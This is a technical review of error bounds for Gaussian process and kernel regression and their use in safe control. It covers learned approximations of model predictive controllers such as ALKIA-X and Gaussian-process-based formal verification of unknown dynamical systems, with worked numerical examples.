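| Kind of bound | True function | Measurement noise | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the prior | Random, drawn from the Gaussian process | Independent and Gaussian | With a stated probability |
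| Bounded norm | Fixed, RKHS norm at most B | Zero mean, thin tails | With a stated probability |
| Bounded noise | Fixed, RKHS norm at most B | Each error below a known limit | Certain |
| Energy-bounded noise | Fixed, RKHS norm at most B | Sum of squared errors below a known limit | Certain |
| Slope limit | Fixed, slope at most L | Each error below a known limit | Certain |

*Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) assumes that the true function was drawn from the Gaussian process prior. The error at any one input is then Gaussian with standard deviation σ(x). On a grid of M points, the chance that the error exceeds c·σ(x) anywhere is at most M·exp(−c²/2), so setting c = √(2 ln(M/δ)) keeps that chance at or below δ. For 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, c is 4.8. Slope limits estimated from the prior limit how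 much the error can grow between grid points. A follow-up, *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), adds bounds on the posterior variance.

This approach is convenient because it needs no B. But its probability is an average over all the plants the prior could have produced, and the engineer has only one plant. Fiedler and colleagues reject it for safe tuning for this reason. It is also not a weaker version of the norm assumption, because a function drawn from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, and so violates ‖f‖ ≤ B for any finite B.

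Both formulas for β given earlier assume that the function has a bounded norm. In this setting, the function is fixed and only the noise is random. The bounds hold even when an algorithm chooses each input based on earlier results, as SafeOpt does.

These error bounds apply to full Gaussian process regression but not automatically to the sparse approximations that large data sets require. Jagdt and colleagues found no approximation with an error bound that holds over the whole input region, so they built one. They replace the kernel with a finite set of sine and cosine features, and their bound adds a term for the part of f that those features cannot represent. A sparse model's formula is easier to verify, but the model's error relative to the plant may be unknown.

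**Bounded noise.** Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, begin with exact measurements. Let s be the kernel sum of smallest norm that passes through all the data. Then

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² − ‖s‖²),

where P(x) is the GPR standard deviation for zero noise. The data alone force the function to have a norm of at least ‖s‖, and only the rest of the allowance B can go into surprises elsewhere. Take B = 2, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and one exact value at x = 0. If that value is 1, the error at x = 1 is at most 1.38. If it is 1.9, nearly the whole allowance is used up, and the limit falls to 0.50. The GPR standard deviation at x = 1 is the same in both cases.

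Noise adds more terms to the bound, and one of them can become large away from the data. With the same kernel and two measurements at 0 and 0.1, this term is nearly five times the limit on the noise at x = 0.3. Reed and colleagues add that inverting the kernel matrix, which this bound requires, can be numerically inaccurate for a Gaussian kernel.

Reed and colleagues' own version avoids that by keeping a noise variance in the regression, which the engineer can set to any value. One form of their bound holds with certainty, and a tighter form holds with probability 1 − δ. They call one corollary of the tighter form uniform, but it only replaces the varying width of the band with its largest value in the region. As stated, the probability still applies to one input at a time, so it does not limit the chance that the true function falls outside the band somewhere in the region.

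**Energy-bounded noise.** Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, limit only the sum of the squared measurement errors, to W² say. The errors need not be independent or average zero, so the bound can cover a drifting sensor. For any positive σₙ, the true function satisfies

f(x) ≤ μ(x) + σ(x)·√(B² + W²/σₙ² − yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y),

where μ and σ are the usual GPR formulas with noise variance σₙ². Minimising the right-hand side over σₙ at each x gives the exact worst case under these assumptions. The search involves a single number, and stopping it early still leaves a valid bound. For one reading of 1 with B = 2 and W = 0.1, choosing σₙ = 0.1 gives an upper limit of 1.19 at the measured input. Letting σₙ shrink towards zero lowers the limit to 1.10, which is exact.

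The energy limit, which caps the sum of the squared errors, is loose when an engineer knows only the maximum size of each error. If each of 100 errors is at most 0.1, their squares can add up to 1, so the bound must allow for a single error of 1, ten times larger than any that can occur.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) calls the deterministic bounds for bounded noise overly conservative and derives probabilistic ones. The probabilistic bounds cover thin-tailed and bounded noise, noise with somewhat heavier tails, and noise for which only a bound on the variance is known. For Gaussian noise, *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) presents a new bound intended for safe tuning.

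### Error bounds for support vector regression

SVR has no σ(x), so the formula β·σ(x) does not directly apply. Maddalena and colleagues derive a deterministic bound for SVR and for kernel ridge regression, whose prediction has the same form as the GPR mean. The bound requires bounded noise and a known limit on the RKHS norm.

The other kinds of bound also become usable with one extra step. Each of them confines the true function to an interval at every input, and that interval does not depend on which model the controller runs. If the interval at some input is 1.4 to 2.0 and the SVR model predicts 1.5, its error there is at most 0.5. An engineer can therefore fit a GPR model to the same data, use it only to compute the intervals, and deploy the shorter SVR formula. In symbols,

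|SVR(x) − f(x)| ≤ |SVR(x) − μ(x)| + β·σ(x).

To get a single error limit for a whole region, a verifier has to bound the right-hand side over that region. This again involves the work of bounding σ, and it requires all the training data, including the points that SVR dropped. But the verifier does this calculation only once, before deployment, and the controller never has to evaluate σ.

Slope limits are even simpler to use and don't require a kernel. Each measurement confines the function to a cone around it, and the overlap of the cones gives the interval of possible values at each input. The intervals are wide when there are few measurements or the slope limit is large.

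### Estimating the RKHS norm from samples

Three of the five kinds of bound need B, and engineers have little intuition for its value. The norm depends on the kernel as well as on the function. For sin(2πx) between −1 and 1, it is 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. The function |x|, which has a kink, has a norm of 1.5 under the least smooth of these kernels and an infinite norm under the other two. Under a Gaussian kernel, the norm is infinite for every function with a kink, including the response of a valve that saturates.

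For a Gaussian kernel of height 1 and width s, B must be at least the function's greatest magnitude and at least s times its steepest slope. These lower bounds can rule out values of B that are much too low, but they cannot confirm that a value is high enough.

A finite number of samples also can't give an upper limit on the true function's norm, because the function can vary by any amount between them. They give only a lower limit, √(yᵀK⁻¹y), which is the norm of the smallest kernel sum through the data and can rise as data are added. For example, sin(2πx) is zero at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the smallest function through those five points is zero everywhere and has norm 0.

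An upper estimate therefore needs a further assumption about how the function behaves between samples. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, by an amount that need not be known. The part of the norm that the samples do not capture then shrinks as a power of h, the largest gap in the sampling grid.

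The simpler algorithm computes the squared norm of the interpolating function on finer and finer grids, fits the curve c − a·hᵇ to the results, and takes √c as the norm at zero grid spacing (h = 0). The second algorithm is meant to give an upper limit. It measures how much the interpolating function changes from each grid to the next, fits a power law to those changes, and sums the remaining changes as a geometric series.

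Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on six functions of one input and three Matérn kernels, with up to 513 sample points. The true norm was finite in 16 cases. The first algorithm came within about 0.1% of it each time and was sometimes slightly low. The second was at most 0.6% too high. It was too low once, returning 4.49873 against a true value of 4.49880 for sin(2πx) and the roughest kernel, although Wenzel and colleagues write that it always gave an upper bound. This tiny shortfall shows that the result is an estimate and not a proven limit. The theory describes what happens as the grid spacing goes to zero, but the algorithms extrapolate from a finite number of grids.

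The method also needs noise-free values on a dense grid, which limits it to models with few inputs, and the theory does not yet cover the Gaussian kernel. It suits a model that imitates an MPC law, because a computer can evaluate the law exactly at any state without running the plant. It does not apply to SafeOpt's own problem, where every value is noisy and sampling a dense grid would mean testing unsafe settings.

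## Kernel models that replace a model predictive controller

A model predictive controller (MPC) has to solve an optimisation problem before every action, and the solver may not finish in time. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) simulated a device that treats a surface with cold plasma and needs a new command every 500 milliseconds. A general-purpose solver on a laptop took 507 milliseconds per command, while a kernel model fitted to the solver's solutions took about 0.1 milliseconds.

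An MPC law is easier to sample than the scores that SafeOpt learns from, because the solver can compute it offline at any state, for training or checking, without noise or risk to the plant. But a nonlinear problem can have several locally optimal solutions, and the sampled law will jump between them unless the solver chooses consistently.

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the exact control law is piecewise linear and can be computed in advance, an approach called explicit MPC. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) point out in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. Nonlinear plants generally have no such exact formula, so the learned law has to be an approximation.

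### How a bounded error preserves the guarantees

Write the plant model as x′ = g(x, u), where x′ is the next state, and call the MPC law f and the learned law h. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε and designs the MPC so that its guarantees survive any error of up to ε in the command. The learned law must then satisfy

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε

at every feasible state, meaning every state for which the MPC problem has a solution. Tokmak and colleagues derive the closed-loop guarantee from this inequality as follows:

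1. At a feasible state x, the command h(x) differs from f(x) by at most ε.
2. The next state is therefore g(x, f(x)) + w, where the disturbance w is one that the MPC design already allows for.
3. The design ensures that the plant stays within its limits under any such disturbance and arrives at another feasible state.
4. The same reasoning applies there, and so at every later step.

The learned law preserves a weaker form of stability, in which the plant approaches a neighbourhood of the target state. A larger approximation error can make that neighbourhood larger. For example, take the plant x′ = 1.1x + u with limits |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 0.85, and the MPC law f(x) = −0.8x. A learned law within 0.05 of f never exceeds the input limit, and it gives |x′| ≤ 0.3|x| + 0.05. From any permitted state, the next state is at most 0.35 from zero. Later states settle within about 0.071 of zero but may never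 reach it.

The MPC makes room for the error by planning with stricter limits than the real ones. Alsmeier and colleagues shrink the input range by ε at each end and shrink the state limits by a margin that grows along the horizon. If an input error of one unit moves the next state by at most Lᵤ, and a difference between two states grows by a factor of at most Lₓ per step, the margin after n steps is

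Lᵤε·(1 + Lₓ + … + Lₓⁿ⁻¹).

In an example with a drone moving vertically, the allowed error ε is 3 newtons in a thrust that ranges from −30 to 30 newtons. After 29 steps, the margins remove 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the permitted velocity range. A larger ε makes the control law easier to learn but shrinks the ranges in which the controller can operate, and if ε is too large, the MPC problem may have no solution.

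The argument applies to the plant model g. A real plant deviates from its model, so the margins must cover that deviation as well as the learning error. Alsmeier and colleagues include a separate term for the deviation.

### Sampling and interpolating the law

Tokmak and colleagues call their algorithm ALKIA-X. It scales the state region to a cube and treats the cube as a single sub-domain at first. It then repeats these steps:

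1. Run the MPC solver on a coarse grid and on one twice as fine. With two states, these have 25 and 81 points in the published experiments.
2. Fit a kernel interpolant to each grid, compute the two RKHS norms, and extrapolate from them to an estimate Γ of the law's own norm.
3. Find a grid spacing for which P·Γ is at most ε, where P is the noise-free GPR standard deviation at the centre of a grid cell.
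4. If this grid has more points than a set maximum, cut the sub-domain in half along every state and start again on each part. Otherwise, sample the law on the grid and fit a separate interpolant in each cell, using only the values at its corners.

Suppose the interpolants in a two-state sub-domain have norms of 0.50 and 0.55. The extrapolation formula gives Γ = 0.50 × (0.55/0.50)^2.25, or about 0.62. With the Matérn kernel from the experiments, P is 0.019 for a grid of 16 by 16 cells and 0.0069 for 32 by 32. The error bounds are then 0.012 and 0.0043. Only the finer grid meets a tolerance of 0.0051, and it requires 1,089 solver runs. The published formula for the spacing replaces P with a simpler, larger bound, so it requires even smaller cells.

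Splitting the domain concentrates samples where the control law changes quickly. The law varies less within a smaller sub-domain, so its estimated norm falls and the bound becomes easier to meet.

At run time, the controller searches a tree for the cell that contains the current state and evaluates the interpolant there. The evaluation requires four kernel values for a two-dimensional state and eight for a three-dimensional one, regardless of how many samples ALKIA-X collected. The learned law can jump at the border between cells because neighbouring interpolants use different corners. Both interpolants are within ε of the true law, so the jump is at most 2ε and does not affect the guarantee.

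Memory and offline time grow much faster than run-time computation. For a Gaussian kernel, the worst-case number of samples is proportional to (√n·‖f‖/ε)ⁿ for n states. Halving ε therefore multiplies this number by 4 for two states and by 16 for four states.

### The reactor and the plasma device

Tokmak and colleagues tested ALKIA-X on two simulated systems. The first is a stirred chemical reactor, in which the controller sets a coolant flow between 0 and 2 every 0.1 seconds and plans 180 steps ahead. The second is a plasma system, in which the controller sets the electrical power and the argon flow and plans 120 steps ahead.

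| | Reactor | Plasma device |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 3 |
| Samples of the MPC law | 1.56 million | 822,000 |
| Offline time on eight cores | 10.3 hours | 69 hours |
| Time per command on a laptop | 44 microseconds | 96 microseconds |
| Error tolerance ε set in advance | 0.0051 | None |
| Largest error observed | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |

For the reactor, ALKIA-X divided the region into 1,996 sub-domains. An earlier neural-network controller for the same reactor used about as many training samples as ALKIA-X but took 500 hours of offline computation and 3 milliseconds to compute each command, on different hardware. Much of the offline time went into extra samples for a statistical test of the network's error, which gave only a probabilistic guarantee.

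The tolerated-error argument applies to the reactor but not to the plasma device, for which Tokmak and colleagues limited the memory for samples and accepted the resulting accuracy. As a result, no ε is guaranteed over the whole region. The observed error of 0.0030 comes from a single simulated treatment. The controller needs 33 MB of memory, which they consider small enough for most microcontrollers, although few have that much built in.

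### Assumptions behind the error bound

The guarantee for the reactor controller depends on Γ, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation is a heuristic that may fail. If Γ is too low, the grid will be too coarse and the error may exceed the tolerance ε. They checked the reactor controller at 90,000 evenly spaced states and found errors of at most half the tolerance, which is good evidence for this one controller but not a proof.

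Two of ALKIA-X's designers later helped develop the superconvergence method for estimating RKHS norms. In that later work, Wenzel and colleagues write that heuristic norm bounds invalidate all safety guarantees. They applied their estimator to the reactor law and obtained a norm of about 46 for the roughest Matérn kernel. An interpolant through 50 random samples then stayed within the resulting error bound at all 10,000 grid points. This test was easy to pass because the bound is so loose. With 50 evenly spread samples, the bound midway between them would be well above 10, while the coolant flow only ranges from 0 to 2. A much smaller norm would probably have passed too.

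ALKIA-X also relies on the unproved assumption that P is largest at the centre of a cell. An engineer could check this with a tool that bounds Gaussian process variance over a box. P depends only on the kernel and on the cell's size relative to its sub-domain, so each relative size would need only one check, and the reactor experiment allowed just four.

The edge of the feasible region is harder to handle. ALKIA-X drops a sub-domain if every sampled state in it is infeasible, so a small feasible pocket between the samples would have no controller. Tokmak and colleagues assume that this does not happen.

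Alsmeier and colleagues avoid the RKHS norm by using slopes, and they replace the kernel model with a neural network. If the network's error at the training states is at most ε₀, and the slopes of the MPC law and the network are at most L₁ and L₂, then the error is at most ε at any state within

(ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂)

of a training state. For a reactor with four states and ε = 0.05, this distance was 0.006, and covering the region took 6.4 million samples. In 16,000 test evaluations, the largest error was 0.0009. The average time per command fell from 20.7 to 0.59 milliseconds, though this reactor needs a command only every 30 seconds and could have used the original MPC.

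This guarantee also relies on an estimate of L₁, which Alsmeier and colleagues computed from finite differences at 10,000 states. Those samples could miss a steeper part of the law. An MPC law can also change abruptly where a constraint starts to take effect. Their theorem needs a nearby training state on the same side of such a change, and they note that dense sampling alone does not ensure this.

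### Fitting only the states the loop can reach

A system that always starts from similar conditions may visit only a small part of the feasible region. In *Safe and High-Performance Learning of Model Predictive Control using Kernel-Based Interpolation*, Rose, Schaub and Findeisen (2024) fit the control law only in that part. Their example is an inverted pendulum with two states, whose starting angle varies by π/8 in either direction.

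The method first simulates the MPC from 2,455 random starting states, with a random error of up to 0.5 added to each command, and draws boxes around the states the pendulum visits. The algorithm then adds training samples one at a time, each at the reachable state where the current model scores worst on a combination of command error and lost performance. After each addition, it simulates the learned controller from random starts and checks whether the controller meets the limits on states, inputs and performance.

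Rose and colleagues stopped after six samples. The learned controller averaged 7.7 microseconds per command, compared with 28.8 milliseconds for the MPC. The model can be so small because it doesn't have to meet a uniform error limit over the whole feasible region. Outside the reachable boxes, its command was wrong by as much as 1.8.

The guarantee comes from the simulations of the learned controller, so the method needs neither an RKHS norm nor an MPC with proven robustness. To be confident at level 1 − ω that at most a fraction q of starts leads outside the computed box, the method needs at least

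(1/q)·(e/(e − 1))·(ln(1/ω) + 2n)

simulations for n states. With q = 1% and ω = 0.00001, this gives the 2,455 runs. If a machine with such a guarantee starts 1,000 times, about ten of those runs could still leave the box. The figure also assumes that real starts follow the same distribution as the simulated ones and that the plant behaves like its model. A push that takes the pendulum outside the boxes voids the guarantee.

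ALKIA-X, by contrast, gives a deterministic guarantee of safety from every feasible state if its assumptions hold. A deterministic proof may still be difficult for a controller with only six terms. Rose and colleagues report that accurately computing the reachable states can be difficult even when the learned controller is an explicit formula.

### The power converter on an 80 MHz microcontroller

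Emilio Maddalena, who helped derive the deterministic kernel error bounds for noisy data, also worked on a learned MPC controller that starts up a step-down power converter while limiting the current in its inductor. EPFL's *Embedded Explicit MPC @ 10 kHz for a Power Converter* (2020) describes the task as running MPC 10,000 times a second, which leaves 100 microseconds per command. In *Embedded PWM Predictive Control of DC-DC Power Converters Via Piecewise-Affine Neural Networks* (2021), Maddalena, Specq and Wisniewski ran the whole control algorithm in under 30 microseconds, or fewer than 2,400 clock cycles, on an inexpensive 80 MHz microcontroller.

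The model on this microcontroller was a neural network, not a kernel model. One of its layers is a small quadratic optimisation problem. Maddalena and Jones (2019) had used the same architecture to learn explicit MPC laws. Training adjusts the small problem so that its solutions imitate those of the larger MPC problem. The engineer chooses the size of the small problem and can solve it in advance for all inputs, as in explicit MPC. The microcontroller then only has to find the region that contains the current input and evaluate that region's linear formula.

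The kernel error bounds do not cover this controller. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Uncertainty Quantification and Controller Approximation* (2023), treats the bounds and the controller in separate parts. The abstracts of the article and the thesis mention training, validation and hardware experiments for the converter, but no proof of stability or of compliance with the current limit. Another part of the thesis uses Gaussian processes to control the temperature of a hospital surgery centre for four days.

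Such a proof is possible for this type of network. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) trains a network with the same architecture on 5,000 samples of a linear MPC law for a DC-DC converter, then verifies it against that law. Mixed-integer programming suits the task because both controllers are piecewise linear. The result would carry over to the network on the microcontroller only if both networks had the same weights and the same reference MPC.

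A kernel model would be hard to fit within the converter's limits. If the microcontroller needs about 100 cycles to compute an exponential, the 2,400 available cycles allow at most 24 Gaussian terms. ALKIA-X needs only four terms for a two-state plant, but storing the reactor's 1.56 million samples at four bytes each would take about 6 MB. A model as small as the six-sample pendulum controller might fit, but its guarantee would be probabilistic.

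### Support vector regression that chooses the horizon

Mostafa, Aly and Elliethy (2022), in *Fast Adaptive Regression-based Model Predictive Control*, keep the optimisation and use SVR to make it smaller. One SVR model predicts how many steps T the MPC should look ahead, up to 40. Another predicts the sample count P, the number of instants at which the solver chooses the input freely. Between these instants, the input varies linearly.

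To create training data, Mostafa and colleagues simulate random reference trajectories and solve each MPC problem repeatedly. They record the smallest T whose average cost is within 5% of the full-horizon cost, and then the smallest P that still meets this limit. The SVR inputs describe the curvature of the upcoming reference, its fast and slow variations (as wavelet coefficients), and the current tracking error. The training set has two million records.

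In simulations of a car's steering and a free-flying robot, the method reduced the average computing time by 61% and 64.5% compared with a fixed 40-step horizon, at a similar control cost. It was also 35% to 52% faster than three other methods for speeding up MPC.

An SVR error does less direct harm in this design than in a controller that replaces the MPC. The optimisation still contains the limits on inputs and states, so a bad prediction cannot produce a forbidden command if the solver finds a feasible solution. Mostafa and colleagues do not prove that a feasible solution will exist at the next step or that the loop is stable. When they severely tightened the constraints, neither their method nor the fixed-horizon MPC found an optimal solution in more than 2% of cycles.

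At a minimum, the predicted sample count P must not be 1, because the spacing between sample instants is (T − 1)/(P − 1) and would require division by zero. The published algorithm does not round or limit the predictions. The SVR tolerance is 0.62, so a prediction can round to the wrong whole number without any training penalty. Proving bounds on the outputs would be hard, because the car model's SVR has at least 160 inputs and may have a very large number of support vectors. A few lines of code can instead enforce bounds by clipping T and P to a valid range.

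Safety also requires that the horizon is never too short for the current state and reference. The training labels measure average cost rather than stability, so even an SVR model that reproduced every label exactly would not guarantee stability. An engineer would have to establish the shortest safe horizon for each state and reference, and prove that the SVR prediction never falls below it. A predicted horizon that is too long wastes computing time and can cause the controller to miss a deadline.

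Part of this proof could become unnecessary if the MPC required every plan to end in a set of states where a simple backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. After the first step of a T-step plan, the remaining T − 1 steps still lead into that set. The next problem therefore has a solution for a horizon of T − 1, and appending the backup controller's actions to the old plan gives a solution for any longer horizon. If the plant model is accurate and the software never shortens the horizon by more than one step per cycle, a solution always exists, whatever the SVR model predicts.

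Mostafa and colleagues' MPC has no such final set. Its reduced sample count is another obstacle, because the rest of the old plan may not form straight lines between the new sample instants. The solver could then fail to find a plan even though a safe one exists, and the controller would have to store the old plan and continue with it.

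## Verifying an unknown system through a Gaussian process model of it

The guarantees for a controller that imitates MPC depend on an accurate model of the plant. If no such model exists, a Gaussian process fitted to the plant's recorded behaviour can be used instead. In *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) use one to find the starting states from which an unknown system will meet a requirement. They divide the state space into cells, bound the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell, and check the requirement on the resulting finite model. In *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) had introduced the approach for one kind of requirement, staying inside a safe region. To their knowledge, it was the first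 method of this type to work without known dynamics.

### From recorded transitions to a finite model

The system moves in discrete time steps. From state x, action a takes it to f(x, a), where f is an unknown deterministic function and a comes from a finite set. Each data point consists of a state, an action and a noisy measurement of the next state. If a controller already chooses the actions, f describes the closed loop and depends only on x.

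Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Skovbekk and colleagues use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A typical PCTL formula requires the system to reach a goal with probability at least 0.95 and to avoid an obstacle until then. The method then takes five steps:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process for each state variable under each action. Two variables and two actions require four models.
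2. Divide the permitted region into cells whose edges follow the edges of the goal and the obstacles. Everything outside the region becomes one extra cell, which the system can never leave.
3. For each cell and action, bound the GPR mean and the largest standard deviation over the cell with the branch-and-bound algorithm of Blaas and colleagues. The range of the mean is the cell's image, the area where the model places the next state.
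4. For each pair of cells, compute a lower and an upper probability of moving from the first to the second.
5. Pass these intervals to a model checker, a program that computes whether a finite model satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

The fourth step depends on where the image lies relative to the target cell. If the image lies inside the target, at a distance ε from its edge, the system arrives there unless the model is wrong by more than ε. The lower probability is the probability that the error is at most ε, and the upper one is 1. If the image lies outside the target at a distance ε, the system can arrive there only if the error exceeds ε. The lower probability is 0, and the upper one is the probability of such an error. If the image straddles the edge, the lower probability is 0 and the upper one is 1.

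Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for β gives the probability of an error larger than ε. Suppose the image is 0.3 from the edge and the largest standard deviation over the cell is 0.1. Then β can be as large as 3. With B = 2, R = 0.1 and an information gain of 45, solving the formula for δ gives 0.018, so the system reaches the target with probability at least 0.982. If there are several state variables, the method multiplies their probabilities.

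The result is an uncertain Markov decision process, a finite model with an interval for each transition probability instead of a single value. For the worst case, the model checker assumes at every step the action and the probabilities within the intervals that do the most harm. In symbols, the lowest probability of meeting the requirement within k steps from cell q is

pₖ(q) = min Σ θ(q′)·pₖ₋₁(q′),

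where the sum runs over all next cells q′ and the minimum covers all actions and all permitted distributions θ. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest probability.

### Three verdicts in a constructed example

In this constructed example, three cells A, B and C lie next to a goal, and the system must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95 without leaving the permitted region. The images of A and C lie 0.3 from the nearest relevant edge, which gives the value of 0.982 computed above.

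| Cell | Image | Transition intervals | Probability of reaching the goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inside the goal | Goal: 0.982 to 1 | 0.982 to 1 | Satisfies |
| B | Partly in A, partly outside the region | A: 0 to 1; outside: 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Undetermined |
| C | Outside the region | Outside: 0.982 to 1 | 0 to 0.018 | Violates |

A cell satisfies the requirement if its lower probability is at least 0.95 and violates it if its upper probability is below 0.95. All other cells are undetermined. Cell A satisfies the requirement because its lower probability is at least 0.95 even when the remaining 0.018 of probability is assumed to lead directly out of the region, which is the worst case.

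Dividing B into smaller cells would determine whether most of it satisfies the requirement. A cell whose image lies at least 0.3 inside A reaches the goal in two steps with probability at least 0.982², or 0.964, and satisfies the requirement. A cell whose image lies well outside A violates it. Smaller cells narrow the undetermined strip between these two groups but cannot remove it, because the image of some cell always falls on the edge of A.

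### What the 95% refers to

Since f contains no randomness, a given starting state and sequence of actions always produce the same trajectory. The probability describes the chance that noise in the training data made the regression inaccurate. If a starting state has a lower probability bound of 0.95 and the model is wrong there, every run from that state may fail, not just 5% of them.

The guarantee also needs an upper bound B on the RKHS norm of f, as SafeOpt's does. Skovbekk and colleagues calculate B, which is usually guessed, by dividing the largest magnitude of f on the region by the square root of the smallest kernel value between any two points there.

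This formula is wrong. For f(x) = x⁵·exp(−x²/2) on the interval from −1 to 1, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the greatest magnitude of f is 0.61 and the smallest kernel value is 0.135, so the formula gives an upper limit of 1.65 on the norm. But the norm must be at least the kernel width times the steepest slope of f, which is 2.4 here, and its actual value is 10.95. The proof shows that each kernel value exceeds the corresponding product f(x)f(x′)/B², but this does not establish the matrix inequality required for the result.

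The formula can also give values too large to use. In the nonlinear example below, it would put B in the tens of thousands, and the error band would extend hundreds of units in each direction in a region only 4 units across. The published verdicts for that example must therefore come from a smaller B. The method remains valid for any B that is a true upper limit, but engineers have to justify that limit another way.

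### The case studies

Skovbekk and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems, including these three:

| System | State variables | Data points | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 100, 500 or 2,000 | Not stated | 2.9, 10.3 or 140 seconds |
| Nonlinear | 2 | 2,000 | 16,384 | 38 minutes |
| Car with a controller | 3 | 100,000 | 280 at first, 309,092 at the end | 35 hours |

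For the linear system, they also built a finite model from the true dynamics. The intervals learned from 100, 500 and 2,000 points were on average 48, 24 and 16 times as wide as the intervals in that model, so twenty times as much data made them only three times narrower. But even with 100 points, the method could prove that some cells met the requirement and that others violated it.

More data can also make the bounds worse. It lengthens the kernel sums, which can loosen the branch-and-bound result at a fixed search depth, as Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) note in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, a preprint of the same method.

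Another obstacle is that the upper bound on information gain used by Skovbekk and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of data points. The noise part of β then grows with the square root of that number, while σ can shrink no faster than one over the square root. The error band therefore always extends at least about 1.2 times the noise level R on either side, although Skovbekk and colleagues expect unlimited data to drive the error to zero. The known bound for the Gaussian kernel grows much more slowly and would solve this problem.

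To measure the effect of cell size, Skovbekk and colleagues varied the finite model of another linear system from 17 to 10,001 states, using 200 data points. Finer cells narrowed the gap between the lower and upper probabilities of meeting the requirement, but each refinement helped less than the one before. In the preprint, going from 65 to 1,601 states raised the time for bounding the Gaussian processes from 16 to 482 seconds. With 1,601 states, computing the transition intervals took 20 seconds and model checking 0.2 seconds. The nonlinear example took 91.2 hours in the preprint and 38 minutes in the 2025 article.

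The third system is a Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Here it represents an aircraft with a feedback controller. The aircraft has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and if it enters a geofenced area it must visit a second area first. Skovbekk and colleagues started with coarse cells and refined only undetermined ones that might still reach a satisfying cell. Twelve rounds of refinement changed the verdicts as follows, measured by volume:

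| Cells | Satisfies | Violates | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 21.4% | 17.5% | 61.1% |
| 309,092 | 49.3% | 26.4% | 24.3% |

For most starting states inside the geofenced area, the analysis could not guarantee that the controller would bring the aircraft to the second area with probability at least 0.95. Some simulated flights from undetermined states succeeded anyway.

The verdicts for the car are the least reliable of the three. A single Gaussian process on 100,000 points would have been too slow, so each cell has its own model, fitted to the nearest 1,000 points, and its own value of B. On a small cell, the faulty formula gives little more than the function's greatest magnitude there. But with a Gaussian kernel, a function has the same norm on a small cell as on the whole region, so these local values of B may be far too low.

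The method would also be difficult to apply to real data, because it assumes exact knowledge of the state before each recorded transition and allows noise only in the state after it. On a real machine, sensors measure both states, so both measurements can contain noise. The 2022 preprint describes this as a limitation.

### Why uncertainty grows over many steps

Each step adds a chance that the model is wrong. In the constructed example, the lower probability is 0.982 after one step, 0.964 after two and 0.947 after three. A cell that needs three such steps to reach the goal is therefore undetermined at a threshold of 0.95.

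For a single model of the whole region, this multiplication is more conservative than necessary. The error band holds at all inputs at once, so if it is correct for the first step, it is also correct for every later one. A method that accounted for this could apply one confidence level to the whole trajectory.

The cells also add uncertainty, because the finite model records which cell the state is in but not where in the cell. Suppose a plant moves 0.3 to the right at every step, and the cells are 1 wide. The image of the cell from 0 to 1 runs from 0.3 to 1.3, so it overlaps the cell. In the finite model, the system could then stay in the cell forever, so the model checker cannot prove that it ever reaches a goal further right. The real plant leaves the cell after at most four steps. With cells 0.25 wide, the image of the first cell runs from 0.3 to 0.55 and no longer overlaps the cell.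 The system in the finite model then has almost no chance of staying there, provided that a learning error larger than the gap of 0.05 is very unlikely.

In the nonlinear example, the undetermined area grew when Skovbekk and colleagues extended the time limit from one step to an unlimited number of steps. They attribute this to the combination of learning error and cell size, and say that a common cause is cells that might lead back to themselves.

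### Following the model's trajectories

An engineer who needs an answer for only one starting area can build a tube around a single predicted trajectory instead of covering the whole state space with cells, as Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues do in *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*. At each time step, the Gaussian process model's state lies inside the tube with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the permitted failure probability.

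Predicting several steps ahead is difficult because the output of one prediction becomes the input of the next. After the first step, that input is uncertain, and a nonlinear model generally turns a Gaussian input into an output that is not Gaussian. The usual approximation, moment matching, replaces this output with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

Moment matching can fail badly. Polymenakos and colleagues tested it on a system in which states between −1 and 1 move towards 0 and all others stay where they are. When the starting states were widely spread, many trajectories never moved, but moment matching predicted that the spread would shrink almost to zero.

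Their own method starts with a box that probably contains the initial state. It then uses the region-wide bound of Cardelli and colleagues to limit how far the next state can be from its predicted value, for every state in the box. The probability of being outside the next box is at most the probability of having left the tube already plus the probability of leaving it at this step. The method chooses the smallest next box that keeps this total below ε. With ε = 0.1 and five steps, splitting ε evenly allows a failure probability of about 2% per step.

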